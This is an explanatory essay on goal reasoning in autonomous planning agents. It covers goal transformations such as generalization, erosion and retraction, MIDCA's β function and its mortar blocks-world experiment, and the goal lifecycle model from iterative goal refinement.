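# Goal transformations, goal refinement and the goal lifecycle in autonomous agents

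## What does it mean for an agent to work on its own goals?

An autonomous agent, in artificial intelligence, is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to serve a goal. In most systems, a person supplies the goal and the agent doesn't change it. Some agents instead hold the goal as data that they can narrow, loosen, postpone, hand to another agent or give up. A goal transformation is an operation that takes a goal and returns a goal, possibly a different one. Goal refinement gradually adds detail to a goal until the agent can act on it (engineers who specify software also use the term for splitting a goal into subgoals). The goal lifecycle is the set of stages a goal can be in and the possible transitions between them.

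Planning researchers call this goal reasoning. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) defines it as the process by which intelligent agents keep reasoning about the goals they pursue, and may change them as a result. People often do this, as when they put a job aside because a supervisor asks for something else, or abandon a project that has become hopeless. Engineers want machines to do it too because a designer can rarely work out in advance which goal a machine should have in every situation it may meet, and the operator may be out of reach when the situation arises. An underwater vehicle, for example, can go weeks without contact.

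### The classical planning problem

Most of the formal work starts from one simple model, for which Nau (2025) gives the standard definitions in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*. A state describes everything about the world that matters to the problem, and an action turns one state into another. A transition system $\Sigma = (S, A, \gamma)$ consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a function $\gamma$ that maps a state and an action to the next state. If an agent cannot perform action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma(s,a)$ is undefined. A plan $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ is a sequence of actions, and $\gamma(s_0, \pi)$ is the state that results from performing them in order, starting in $s_0$.

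A classical planning problem is a triple $P = (\Sigma, s_0, g)$, where $\Sigma$ is the transition system, $s_0$ is an initial state, and $g$ is a goal formula, which is a set of simple facts that should be true or false at the end. A plan $\pi$ solves the problem if $\gamma(s_0, \pi) \in S_g$, where $S_g$ is the set of all states that satisfy $g$.

Nau's teaching example has a robot, two containers and three loading docks, with dock 1 next to the other two. The robot starts at dock 2 carrying container 1, and the goal is a formula with one condition, that container 1 is at dock 1. The robot can achieve this in two actions, by driving to dock 1 and putting the container down. A longer plan in which it then drives on to dock 3 is also a solution, because the formula places no condition on where the robot ends up. Anything the person who set the goal cared about but left out of the formula has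 no effect on which plans count as solutions.

The model is simple because it makes many assumptions. In *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues review the eight that textbooks list, including that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, the agent knows the complete state, every action has exactly one outcome, and the planner can ignore anything that happens while it is planning. They add a ninth that the textbooks had left unstated, "Static Goals", under which the planner's goal does not change. The goal comes from outside, before planning starts. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy*, Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues (2013) similarly describe planning systems in general as programs that receive their goals and cannot modify them. The assumption also persists in much newer systems. *LLM-based Agentic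 Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, gives a general algorithm in which the goal $g$ stays fixed unless the framework has an optional step for updating it.

### When the goal goes stale

Suppose a commander orders an agent to secure a town centre. The agent finds a correct plan and sets off, and meanwhile the battle moves to a neighbouring district. If the agent carries out the plan, it will still achieve the goal $g$, but the result will be worth nothing to the commander because $g$ is out of date. Planning again from the current state does not help, since any new plan would also be a plan to achieve $g$.

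This differs from the problems that planning researchers usually study. Nau lists things that go wrong for a service robot fetching an object: the gripper slips on the doorknob, the door is locked, a navigation error takes the robot to the wrong room. In all of these the goal still holds and the agent needs another way to reach it. Planning research has helped much more with such cases than with ones like the town centre, perhaps partly because it long concentrated on making plans and gave little attention to carrying them out. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2013) complained that the field had produced many planners and very few actors, meaning programs that act. A planner that never executes anything has no chance to find out that its goal is obsolete. Their later textbook, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024),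 does include actors that repair their plans and possibly revise their goals, though the section on goal reasoning takes up about one page of the 550-page manuscript.

An agent's goals can change even in a finite, predictable world. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues illustrate this with old adventure games in which a player types or clicks commands such as "open" and "pick up". Nothing in the game world moves until the player does, but a character whom the player meets halfway through may ask for an object, which gives the player a new goal. An off-the-shelf classical planner cannot handle this systematically, because its input specifies a goal but not how that goal might change. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues call a problem closed if its goals are settled in advance and open if working out which goals to pursue is part of the problem.

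Formally, an agent that works on its own goals needs only one function besides $\gamma$, which takes the agent from state to state. This second function, usually written $\beta$, takes the current state and goal and returns a goal, $\beta(s, g) = g'$, which may be the same as $g$. The difficult part is deciding what $\beta$ should return. Aha points out that if a designer could write down a complete table of the right goal for every possible state, the agent could look up its goal without reasoning about it. The subject therefore covers cases where that table is incomplete and nobody is available to complete it.

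Paredes and Ruml argued in 2017, as Cardona-Rivera and colleagues report, that goal reasoning amounts to ordinary planning at several levels of abstraction rather than a separate subject. On that view, an agent whose fixed goal is to win the battle treats securing the town centre as one step in a plan, which it can replace like any other. I think this is right whenever somebody has written the higher goal down in a form the planner can use.

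Often nobody has written down the higher goal in a form the agent can use. The commander's reasons for wanting the town centre may exist only in the commander's head, or may be too vague to write as a goal formula. The agent then has to treat the lower goal as open to question without being able to consult the higher one.

### Goals, objectives, tasks and intentions

The gap between a goal and the reasons behind it calls for two terms. A goal is a condition on the world that an agent is to bring about or maintain, in a form the agent can inspect and change. The objective is the purpose for which a person or process set the goal, and the goal may express it well or badly. In the example, "the town centre is secure" is the goal, and the objective has more to do with the course of the battle. The literature often uses the two words interchangeably. Separating them lets us describe an agent that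 changes its goal but still serves the objective, or one that follows its goal literally but fails the objective. It also lets us define goal drift as a growing gap between what an agent pursues and the objective, where whoever set the goal has not agreed to the change.

A task is an activity to perform, such as "survey the coast of the island". Some authors count tasks as goals, distinguishing declarative goals, which describe a state of the world, from procedural goals, which are procedures to carry out. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) follows this usage. Its simulated rescue boat looks for tsunami survivors and carries them to a base, and its planner works entirely by breaking tasks into smaller tasks. A procedure alone gives the boat no way to detect that the procedure's purpose has already been achieved or has become impossible.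 Each goal therefore has two tests, one for "succeeded" and one for "unachievable", and the boat drops the goal when either holds, even if the procedure is unfinished.

In belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, an intention is a goal, or a plan for one, that the agent has committed to and is pursuing. Computer scientists drew this design from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, and desires are conditions it would like to see hold. A typical BDI agent chooses from a library of plans written by its programmer, whereas a classical planner computes plans from scratch. Each plan is stored with the goal it serves and the beliefs under which it makes sense. When a goal arrives, the agent looks up the plans that fit, picks one and starts on it. A step of that plan may itself be a goal, in which case the agent returns to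 the library, and if the plan fails the agent can try another. An agent may desire two incompatible things, but it should not intend both. It also does not reconsider what to do at every step, which saves effort but means it may pursue an intention for too long.

### Reaching a condition and keeping it true

The docking robot has an achievement goal, which ends once the agent has made some condition true. Other goals are maintenance goals, which ask the agent to keep a condition true for as long as it operates. The classical definition of a solution can't directly express maintenance goals because it requires only that the goal hold in the last state of the plan. Under that definition, a plan that drives a car through a wall is a solution if the car ends up at the right address.

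*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a volume of workshop papers, includes one by Robert Bobrow and colleagues on a simulated driver in a grid of city streets. The driver has an achievement goal, to follow a route, and some safety goals in the background. It begins a turn on a patch of ice and loses traction. In the first version, it treats the skid like any other deviation from its route, turns the wheel further and crashes into the building on the corner. In the second version, a monitoring layer compares what the car does with what the driver expected. When the two differ, the driver suspends the route goal and turns to its safety goals, steering in the direction of movement and braking. It misses the turn, stops beyond the ice, then resumes the route goal and computes a new path. This is one scenario in a simulator, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how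 often it helps.

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues suggest that this pattern is general. They posit that every agent that reasons about goals has a set of invariant conditions, and that a violated invariant gives it reason to check whether its goals need changing. They leave the formal development to later work, and the proposal may not cover opportunities, where no invariant is violated but something better becomes available.

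Temporal logic, a logic for describing sequences of states, can express both kinds of goal exactly. Let the world pass through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and let $\varphi$ be a condition.

- "Eventually $\varphi$", with the symbol $\Diamond\varphi$, is true at $s_i$ if $\varphi$ holds in $s_i$ or in some later state.
- "Always $\varphi$", with the symbol $\Box\varphi$, is true at $s_i$ if $\varphi$ holds in $s_i$ and in every later state.

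Each operator can be defined from the other, since $\Box\varphi$ means the same as $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. An achievement goal has the form $\Diamond\varphi$ and a maintenance goal the form $\Box\varphi$. $\Diamond\varphi$ has no deadline and does not require $\varphi$ to last, so a container that reaches the dock and leaves an hour later has satisfied it. $\Box\varphi$ fails permanently the first time $\varphi$ is false. The driver on the ice lost control for a moment and so failed "always in control", but it can still satisfy the weaker $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ by regaining control every time it loses it. Version 3 of PDDL, the common language for stating planning problems, has similar operators, "always" and "sometime" (its word for "eventually"), which constrain the states a plan passes through as well as the one it ends in.

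### A rover with a low battery

Later sections return to the following invented example. A rover must photograph sites A, B and C at high resolution and deliver the images before sunset. Let $d_A$ mean that a high-resolution image of site A has reached the scientists, and likewise for B and C. The goal is $\Diamond(d_A \wedge d_B \wedge d_C)$ with sunset as a deadline. The rover also has a maintenance goal, $\Box(\text{charge} > \text{reserve})$, because it may not restart if its battery goes flat. Partway through the day the battery runs low, and no remaining plan will both deliver all three images in time and keep the charge above the reserve.

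A classical planner reports failure at this point, although most of what the scientists wanted is still within reach. The rover could take coarser pictures, leave out a site, deliver late, or ask another rover for help. The best choice depends on the scientists' objective, which the goal formula does not contain. For the same goal, three coarse images may be worth more than two sharp ones if the scientists want to compare the rock at the three sites, but may be worthless if they are looking for fine layers in the rock at any one site.

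Four research traditions have formalised situations like the rover's. Researchers in continuous planning and goal reasoning study how an agent should change its goals while it plans and acts. BDI researchers study how an agent program should commit to goals, suspend them and drop them. Hierarchical planning researchers study how to break a large goal or task into parts that an agent can carry out, and researchers in goal-oriented requirements engineering study how designers can turn a broad goal into precise requirements before building a system. The four traditions developed largely separately. Aha remarks that researchers in several disciplines have studied goal reasoning for decades under different terminology, and his own group's 2014 goal lifecycle resembles one that Harland and colleagues published for BDI agents the same year, with a Mars rover as their demonstration. Some work now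 connects the traditions. For example, Rizzo and colleagues use a hierarchical planner both to carry out the rescue boat's goals and to generate new ones.

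## In what ways can an agent change a goal?

When the rover's battery runs low, an ordinary planner can only report that no plan reaches the goal. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) proposed that the planner should also be able to change the goal. Continuous planning is planning in a world that keeps changing. Planners of the time responded to new information by revising the plan they were building, which Cox and Veloso argued was often insufficient. They extended PRODIGY, a planner that searches through possible states of the world, so that when the world changed it could select a suitable change to its goal and then solve the altered problem completely. They tested it on air campaign planning and concentrated on changes in available resources.

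Cox and Veloso called a change to a goal a goal transformation and drew up a taxonomy of these transformations. The idea goes back to Ryszard Michalski's theory of learning, in which solving a problem is a series of named operations on a body of knowledge. Cox and Veloso applied similar operations to the conditions an agent is trying to bring about.

### Moving a goal up, down and sideways

We can write the rover's condition for site A, $d_A$, as $\text{delivered}(A, \text{high})$, where "delivered" is the predicate and $A$ and "high" (the resolution) are its arguments. An agent can change a predicate, change an argument, or change which conditions belong to the goal.

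Generalization moves the predicate up a class hierarchy. Every image the rover has delivered is also one it has captured, so a designer could make "captured" the parent class of "delivered". If the rover has enough power to take the picture but too little to transmit it, it can generalize the goal to $\text{captured}(A, \text{high})$ and keep the picture in memory. Specialization moves the predicate down the hierarchy, which makes sense when the rover has more resources than expected, for example if the sky clears and the battery recharges.

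Abstraction replaces an argument of a goal with a more general one, and concretion replaces it with a more specific one. Suppose the rover's map classifies site A and several other places as layered outcrops. Abstraction turns the goal into $\text{delivered}(\text{some layered outcrop}, \text{high})$, so the rover can photograph whichever layered outcrop is closest. Concretion changes "some layered outcrop" to a particular one, as an agent must do when it receives a vague order and has to decide what the order refers to. If a goal has several conditions and the rover abstracts A, B and C all to "some layered outcrop", a single photograph satisfies all three conditions unless the goal also requires the outcrops to be different.

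Erosion lowers a value in a goal along an ordered scale, and escalation raises it. If the rover's camera has low, medium and high settings, erosion turns $\text{delivered}(A, \text{high})$ into $\text{delivered}(A, \text{medium})$, and escalation turns it back. The scale can also be numeric, as with the charge the rover must keep in reserve. An agent can also move a goal along a hierarchy of parts, for instance from photographing all of site A to photographing only its north face.

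Retraction removes a condition from the goal, and insertion adds one. The rover might retract site C, or insert a goal to recharge. Planners on some underwater vehicles already do both, adding goals during a mission if resources are plentiful and removing low-priority goals if the vehicle uses more resources than expected. Research on goal reasoning has concentrated on insertion. In goal-driven autonomy, one well-known approach, an agent compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any difference, and formulates a goal from the explanation. For example, if the agent concludes that a truck isn't moving because it is stuck in mud, it adopts the goal of freeing the truck.

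Ordinary planners also perform insertions and retractions, on a smaller scale. A planner whose goal is to photograph site A needs the rover to be there first, so it adds that as a subgoal, a kind of insertion. Veloso and colleagues (1998) worked on changes in the world that happen during planning, and used monitors that track the reasons for a planner's decisions. If the planner has included a step to clean dust off the lens and the wind then cleans it, the reason for the step is gone, and cutting it from the plan amounts to retracting its subgoal.

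Substitution replaces a goal with an equivalent one. The equivalence can be purely logical, as when $\neg(\neg d_A \vee \neg d_B)$ replaces $d_A \wedge d_B$, or semantic, meaning that it depends on facts about the world. For example, the rover might replace "photograph site A" with "photograph grid square 14" because its map has site A in that square. If the map is wrong, the two goals are not equivalent and the rover has accidentally changed its goal.

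The last entry, the identity transformation, leaves the goal unchanged. Including it makes keeping a goal one of the options the agent chooses from.

These transformations can be combined, and some useful changes need a combination. For example, if the battle moves to a neighbouring district after the commander orders the agent to secure the town centre, no single step up or down a hierarchy leads from the town centre to that district. The agent could get there by abstracting $\text{secured}(\text{town centre})$ to $\text{secured}(\text{the contested district})$, then making that concrete again with the district where the fighting is now. The abstract goal is a guess about why the commander wanted the town centre. If the commander wanted it for its radio mast, the new goal doesn't serve that purpose, even though each step was reasonable on its own.

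### Which changes make a goal easier?

If every state that satisfies a goal $g$ also satisfies a new goal $g'$, then the set of goal states grows or stays the same, $S_g \subseteq S_{g'}$, and any plan that achieves $g$ also achieves $g'$. Such a change can make an unsolvable problem solvable but never the reverse. Generalization, abstraction and retraction have this property. Specialization, concretion and insertion shrink the set, so they can make a solvable problem unsolvable. A logical substitution leaves the set unchanged.

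This depends on the hierarchy being correct. If a designer puts "delivered" under a parent class that doesn't include all delivered images, generalization will exclude states that the original goal allowed.

Erosion is less consistent, because its effect depends on what the value means. If "medium" means "at least medium", a sharp image satisfies the eroded goal and the set has grown. If it means "exactly medium", the eroded goal excludes the sharp image the scientists first asked for, and the two sets don't overlap. The direction can also flip. Lowering the number in "charge above 30%" makes the goal easier, while lowering the number in "temperature below 30 degrees" makes it harder. So a designer has to specify which direction is easier for each value.

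### The functions β and choose

A taxonomy lists the possible changes without saying when an agent should make them. Cox later worked with others on an agent architecture called MIDCA (the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture), whose developers gave goal transformations a formal definition. They modelled it on the standard definition of an action in planning. An action has a name, preconditions and effects, and it changes the state. A transformation $\delta$ has four parts and changes the goal:

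$$\delta = (\text{head}(\delta),\ \text{parameter}(\delta),\ \text{pre}(\delta),\ \text{res}(\delta))$$

For generalization, the parts are as follows.

- The head is the name, "generalization".
- The parameter is the current goal $g_c = p(\text{obj}_1, \text{obj}_2)$, a predicate $p$ that relates two objects.
- There are three preconditions. The predicate and the objects must be of the kinds the transformation covers, $p$ must have a parent class $p'$ below the artificial top of the hierarchy, and the current state $s$ must lack the resources for $g_c$.
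- The result is $p'(\text{obj}_1, \text{obj}_2)$, which is the same relation one class higher.

Specialization, the reverse of generalization, requires that a child class exist and that resources be in surplus. Only the resource test depends on the current state of the world. The definition names this test but doesn't specify how to carry it out, so a programmer has to write it for each domain.

Let $\Delta$ be the ordered set of transformations available to the agent. The function $\beta(s, g_c) = g'$ from the previous section can then do its work in two stages. First it calls a function named choose, which goes through $\Delta$ from the start:

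1. If no transformations are left, return the empty sequence.
2. Otherwise look at the first one. If all its preconditions hold, put it in the sequence and continue with the rest of $\Delta$.
3. If any precondition fails, skip it and continue with the rest.

Then $\beta$ applies the chosen transformations one after another, which gives $g' = \delta_m(\dots\delta_2(\delta_1(g_c)))$.

Choose selects every transformation whose preconditions hold, once each, without comparing them. If a low battery triggers both eroding the resolution and retracting site C, the rover will do both and deliver two coarse images, even if either change alone would have saved enough power. On the other hand, one call moves a goal up by at most one class, so the agent may need several calls to reach a goal it can achieve. Choose also tests all the preconditions against the original goal, so a transformation may no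 longer be appropriate when $\beta$ applies it, because an earlier one has changed the goal. A designer can avoid most of these problems by writing careful preconditions, but must then build all the judgement into them. MIDCA's developers acknowledge that they have no general method for selecting among transformations or for deciding whether to change the goal or the plan.

Insertion, written $\delta^*() = g$, needs separate handling because it takes no goal as input. The agent keeps an agenda of goals, and $g_c$ is the current one. If choose returns only an insertion, $\beta$ adds the new goal to the agenda and leaves $g_c$ unchanged. If choose returns an insertion and other transformations, $\beta$ adds the new goal and applies the others to $g_c$ in place on the agenda. An agent that starts with no goal can obtain one in the same way, as $\beta(s_0, \varnothing)$.

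Once goals can change, plans have to follow. A replanning function $\varphi$ takes the current state, the current goal and whatever remains of the old plan, and returns a plan for the current goal. After each action $a_i$ the agent goes through three updates:

$$s_{i+1} = \gamma(s_i, a_i), \qquad g_{i+1} = \beta(s_{i+1}, g_i), \qquad \pi_{i+1} = \varphi(s_{i+1}, g_{i+1}, \text{rest of } \pi_i)$$

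If $\beta$ always returns the goal it received and $\varphi$ always returns the rest of the old plan, this is ordinary plan execution.

The inputs to $\beta$ are the state and the current goal, but not the original goal, so specialization may not restore the original goal when conditions improve. Suppose that "captured" has two child classes, "delivered" and "backed up", and that the rover has generalized from "delivered" to "captured". When the battery recovers, specialization could change the goal to "backed up", and the rover would store a second copy of an image that the scientists never receive. Specialization reliably restores the original goal only if the parent class has a single child or the agent has kept a record of that goal. A designer could easily add such a record, but the definition of $\beta$ doesn't require one.

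### Six operations on goals

Changing a goal is only one of the things an agent does with it. By 2017 MIDCA's developers had placed it in a list of six goal operations:

- Goal formulation creates a new pending goal.
- Goal selection picks an active goal from the pending ones.
- Goal change turns a goal into a similar one.
- Goal monitoring watches whether a goal is still useful.
- Goal delegation gives a goal to another agent.
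- Goal achievement executes actions that make the goal true.

They distinguish these from planning operations, such as working out a plan for a goal that the agent has committed to.

MIDCA's developers claim that every goal operation is a kind of transformation, but they formalize only formulation (as insertion) and change. The claim fits some of the other operations poorly. Monitoring evaluates a goal, which the agent may then keep (identity) or drop (retraction). Achievement consists of executing actions, which $\gamma$ already describes as state changes. The list of operations is perhaps more useful as a checklist of what a goal-managing agent must be able to do than as a set of functions from goals to goals.

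Delegation fits better if there are two agendas. If a second rover is near site C, the first rover can retract $d_C$ from its own agenda while the second inserts it. Cox, Elahi and Cleereman (2003) used transformations across agents in roughly this way to coordinate several cooperating planners, each covering a domain with its own capabilities. The planners distributed tasks among themselves and joined the resulting partial plans without a central coordinator. The research was preliminary and illustrated with examples from transport logistics, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how well.

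The function $\beta$ covers only one agent's goals, so it doesn't describe what happens after delegation, when the receiving agent may apply its own transformations to the goal. If the first rover delegates $\text{delivered}(C, \text{high})$ and the second runs short of power, the second may erode the goal to "medium", and the first has no goal left that would prompt it to notice. To detect the change, the first rover would have to keep at least a monitoring goal for site C.

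### Three joints and one piece of mortar

MIDCA's developers tested goal change in a version of the blocks world that includes mortar. The blocks world is a standard planning exercise in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. The goal $\text{on}(A,B)$ means that block A is on block B, and $\text{stable-on}(A,B)$ means that a piece of mortar also holds it in place. "On" is the parent class of "stable-on".

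In their worked example the agent has to build a tower of four blocks, with D at the bottom and then A, C and B. The goal is

$$\{\text{stable-on}(A,D),\ \text{stable-on}(C,A),\ \text{stable-on}(B,C)\}$$

This needs three pieces of mortar, and there is only one.

MIDCA runs two cycles. The cognitive cycle deals with the world. It perceives, interprets what it perceives, evaluates whether its goals are still relevant, selects the goals to pursue, plans, and acts. The metacognitive cycle has matching phases, but its input is a trace of what the cognitive cycle has been doing and its actions change the cognitive cycle. In the example, the cognitive cycle selects the three stable-on goals and its planner finds no plan. The trace records this. An expert has given the metacognitive cycle the expectation that planning should produce a non-empty plan for the selected goals, so the empty result counts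 as an anomaly. In response the metacognitive cycle adopts a goal of its own, which is that the tower goal should be achievable. Its plan for this has one step, to transform the tower goal. Generalizing two of the three conditions gives

$$\{\text{on}(A,D),\ \text{on}(C,A),\ \text{stable-on}(B,C)\}$$

On its next pass the cognitive cycle selects this goal, and the planner finds a plan.

The idea of having goals about one's own goals is older than MIDCA. Around 1980, researchers on meta-planning described planners that, on detecting a conflict between their ordinary goals, acquire the goal of resolving it. In the tower example, the higher goal requires only that the new goal be achievable, not that it stay close to the old one. An agent could also satisfy it by retracting every goal, a danger that MIDCA's developers warn about. The agent stays close to the original tower because the only transformation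 available is a single step up the hierarchy.

The example also doesn't explain how the agent chooses which joint keeps its mortar. Generalization, as defined, works on one condition at a time, so the agent has to apply it twice, and any of the three joints could keep its mortar. The agent ends up with mortar between the top two blocks. The experiment's scoring gives all three choices the same value, but they might not be equally good for someone who wanted a tower that stays up.

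### Inside the planner or above it

An agent can also relax a goal during planning. MIDCA uses SHOP, a hierarchical planner that breaks tasks down using methods written by an engineer. The engineer can give the stacking method a precondition that checks for mortar, so that the plan uses mortar if there is some and stacks the blocks dry if there isn't. The agent then needs no extra cycle of reasoning to change the goal.

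If goal changes are written into the planning methods, the engineer has to foresee each shortage and write a fallback for it. Changing the goal at the metacognitive level takes more computation, since the planner first has to fail and the agent then has to reason about the failure. However, this mechanism works with any planner, and it makes the change explicit, so the agent can reason about it.

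That explicitness seems to me the stronger reason to prefer the metacognitive version, at least where people need to check what an agent is doing. When a method silently falls back to dry stacking, the stored goal can still be "stable-on" while the agent plans for "on", so a person who inspects the goal will get the wrong idea of what the agent is building. When the metacognitive cycle generalizes the goal, the agent stores the weaker goal in memory.

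The metacognitive version can change a goal by retracting it and inserting another. These two operations are enough to produce every other change in the taxonomy, but they can also replace any goal with any other. For example, an agent could retract the tower goal and insert a goal to clear the table. Generalization is safer because the hierarchy restricts which goal the agent may insert, so designers exercise much of their control over the agent's goals by defining the hierarchy.

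### What the experiment measured

MIDCA's developers compared an agent that could change its goals with one that could not. They collected data from 260 runs, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. An agent earned one point for each block in a tower and another for each pair of blocks joined with mortar. The developers reported each score as a percentage of what the agent would have earned if every tower had been fully mortared.

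Both agents did equally well when there was enough mortar. When mortar was scarce relative to the number of goals, the score of the agent with fixed goals fell to zero over part of the range, while the agent that could change its goals kept earning points. The developers also looked at two slices of the data, one with 100 goals and varying mortar, the other with five pieces of mortar and a varying number of goals. In the second slice, performance fell more steeply without goal change as the number of goals grew.

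A four-block tower with full mortar is worth 7 points, 4 for the blocks and 3 for the joints. With only one piece of mortar, an agent that changes its goal earns 4 + 1 = 5 points, while an agent with a fixed goal finds no plan, builds nothing and earns 0. In general, when $m$ pieces of mortar are too few for a tower of $n$ blocks, the agent that changes its goal earns $n + m$ of the $2n - 1$ possible points. Even with no mortar, it earns $n/(2n-1)$ of the maximum, which is always more than half. A large part of the measured advantage therefore comes from this scoring choice.

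These results depend on how the towers are scored. If a mortared joint were worth 10 points, the same four-block tower would earn 14 out of 34, or about 41%. If only a fully mortared tower counted, both agents would earn nothing. If a dry tower were likely to fall on someone, a fixed goal would be the better policy, because building nothing does no harm. The experiment shows that an agent that can switch to an easier goal does better than one that can't, provided that partial success has value and the agent's hierarchy of goals matches that value. Under those conditions, the result nearly follows from the way the experiment is set up.

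The comparison also uses a weak baseline. Oversubscription planning, an established branch of the field, selects a subset of goals to pursue when the agent can't achieve them all. Applied to the tower, it would drop two of the three stable-on conditions and mortar A onto D. If a stack of two blocks counts as a tower, that earns 3 points. Retraction alone would then close more than half of the gap between 0 and 5, and generalization would add the remaining 2 points in this case.

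In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) argued that goals, as planning researchers usually conceive of them, are an insufficient basis for choosing actions and can't be the only expression of what an agent is after. A goal sorts states into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A dry tower and an empty table both fail the stable-on goal, which doesn't rank one above the other. Utilities, numbers that express how much an outcome is worth, do rank them, but Wellman and Doyle noted that they lack many of the computational advantages of goals. They tried to combine some of the advantages of both by defining the meaning of goals in terms of preferences.

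An agent's planning problem can also include utilities and costs from the start. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, by Benton, Do and Kambhampati, describes planning in which goals are soft constraints with utilities and actions have costs. The planner looks for the best trade-off between the two. If the tower problem had a utility of 1 for each block in place and 1 for each mortared joint, such a planner could find the 5-point tower without changing any goal. This supports the view in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) that goal reasoning is ordinary planning.

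However, someone has to supply the utilities. A class hierarchy requires much less of the designer, who only has to state that "on" is the next best thing to "stable-on", not by how much. That is enough for the tower, because there is only one way to weaken the goal. The rover has several ways, since it can erode the resolution, retract a site or generalize from "delivered" to "captured". A hierarchy for each of these doesn't show which change the scientists would mind least. The less a designer specifies about the relative worth of outcomes, the more arbitrary the agent's choice among transformations becomes.

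### Letting a person steer

A person who knows the objective can make that choice instead. Cox and Veloso encountered this in practice when they connected PRODIGY to ForMAT, a tool for planning military force deployments. They note that people state goals at different levels of abstraction and may mix top-level goals with subgoals when they explain what a plan should do. A program that works with people therefore has to handle goals at any of these levels.

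*Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2007) built goal transformations into mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program make a plan together. The paper presents planning to the user as moving goals around a space until they are in balance with the available resources and the constraints of a changing environment. Most mixed-initiative systems instead present planning as search, working forwards and backwards through the preconditions and effects of actions. In Cox and Zhang's approach, users see a visual representation of the problem and can set goals, assign resources to them and shift the goals along various dimensions as conditions change. They don't need to know how the underlying planner works.

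They then compared how people performed under the two models and found that many users did better with goal manipulation, though some may have done as well or better with search. Cox and Zhang (2005), in *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, had reported the same result two years earlier. The finding suggests that people can think in terms of moving goals up, down and along scales, which is some reason to use the same vocabulary when an agent has to report a change of goal to its operator. It is weak evidence about agents that transform goals on their own, because the user in the study could judge whether a weakened goal was still worth having. In the mortar experiment, that judgement was built into the scorer.

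## What stages does a goal pass through, from adoption to completion?

The function $\beta$ takes a goal and returns a goal, but it does not record the agent's progress toward either. Suppose the rover has photographed site A, is driving to site B and has no plan yet for site C. The conditions $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ look alike in its goal formula, although giving up A now, unlike giving up C, would waste a photograph. An agent with several goals therefore needs to store its progress on each one.

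In 2014, Roberts, Vattam and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory and several partner firms proposed a formal model of the goal lifecycle in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*. In this model, an agent takes a goal through a series of modes, adding constraints at each step until it has something it can execute. The idea comes from a theory of planning.

### Planning as narrowing down

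In the 1990s, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues described planning as refinement search, in which the planner starts with every possible plan and rules plans out, rather than adding steps to a plan until it is complete. Each node in the search is a set of constraints and represents all the plans that satisfy them. A refinement splits a node into children with additional constraints. If a child's constraints contradict each other, no plan satisfies them, so the planner abandons that child and tries another.

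For the rover, the constraint "visit A before B" rules out every plan that goes to B first. If the planner then adds "reach B by noon" and the work at A takes all morning, no plan satisfies both constraints, and the planner has to drop one.

Roberts and colleagues apply the same scheme to goals. The agent starts with every possible execution that would achieve the goal, and narrows this set until it has one to carry out. Classical planning covers only the middle of this process, after the agent decides whether to pursue the goal and before scheduling and monitoring.

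### The goal node

The record that the agent keeps for a goal $g$ is a goal node, which has four parts:

$$N_g = \langle C_g,\ X_g,\ x,\ o \rangle$$

- $C_g$ is the set of constraints on the goal.
- $X_g$ is the set of expansions, meaning the possible ways of achieving $g$.
- $x$ is the expansion from $X_g$ that the agent has currently chosen.
- $o$ is the mode, the stage that the goal has reached.

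A constraint can set a deadline, put two activities in order, require a condition to stay true, or limit a resource. It can also limit the agent's own computation, such as the memory it may use for the goal. Hard constraints must hold at all times, and soft constraints only where possible.

The model also divides constraints by origin, $C_g = C_g^{\text{given}} \cup C_g^{\text{added}}$. The given constraints come from whatever started the process, such as a human operator or a program that coaches a team of robots. The agent adds the others during refinement. The rover's sunset deadline is given, while "take the northern route to A" is added. When the northern route turns out to be blocked, the rover can drop that constraint without asking anyone, but the deadline belongs to the scientists. The definition records this split but has no rule that stops an agent from deleting a given constraint,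 although such a rule would be an obvious way to limit goal drift.

An expansion can be a plan, a simple rule, a set of subgoals, a switch from one behaviour to another, or a learning procedure. Roberts and colleagues define the term this broadly because robots usually have several layers of control, each with its own representation of the world. If the goal is to hold a certain depth, the expansion might be a single number that the agent passes to the depth controller.

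### From formulated to finished

Six strategies move a goal forward, and each leaves the goal in a mode named after the strategy. Some details here come from Aha, who gives a later, simplified version of the lifecycle.

1. Formulate creates the goal node and sets its first constraints. In many systems this is a fixed trigger that fires on some observation.
2. Select chooses which formulated goals to pursue, after checking that their prerequisites hold and that the agent has the resources.
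3. Expand generates the possible expansions, and for each one a set of expectations about how its execution should go.
4. Commit picks one expansion, using whatever measure of quality suits the domain.
5. Dispatch sends that expansion for execution, perhaps after more scheduling, and fixes the criteria by which the agent will judge progress.
6. Finish marks the goal as done once the expansion has run its course without trouble. The agent may keep the node as a source for later decisions.

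The agent can also drop a goal from any active mode, so many goals never finish.

Each mode leaves fewer executions open than the one before. When the rover selects $d_A$, it rules out leaving site A for later. Expanding the goal narrows the choice to, say, three routes, and committing narrows it to one. If $K(C)$ is the set of executions that achieve $g$ and satisfy the constraints $C$, then adding a constraint $c$ can only shrink it:

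$$K(C \cup \{c\}) \subseteq K(C)$$

Every execution that survives therefore still achieves the original goal and meets the given constraints. Generalization and abstraction, by contrast, enlarge the set of goal states. If the expansions do what the agent's model predicts, the agent can't weaken a goal that only moves forwards. The goal can change only when something goes wrong and the agent moves it backwards.

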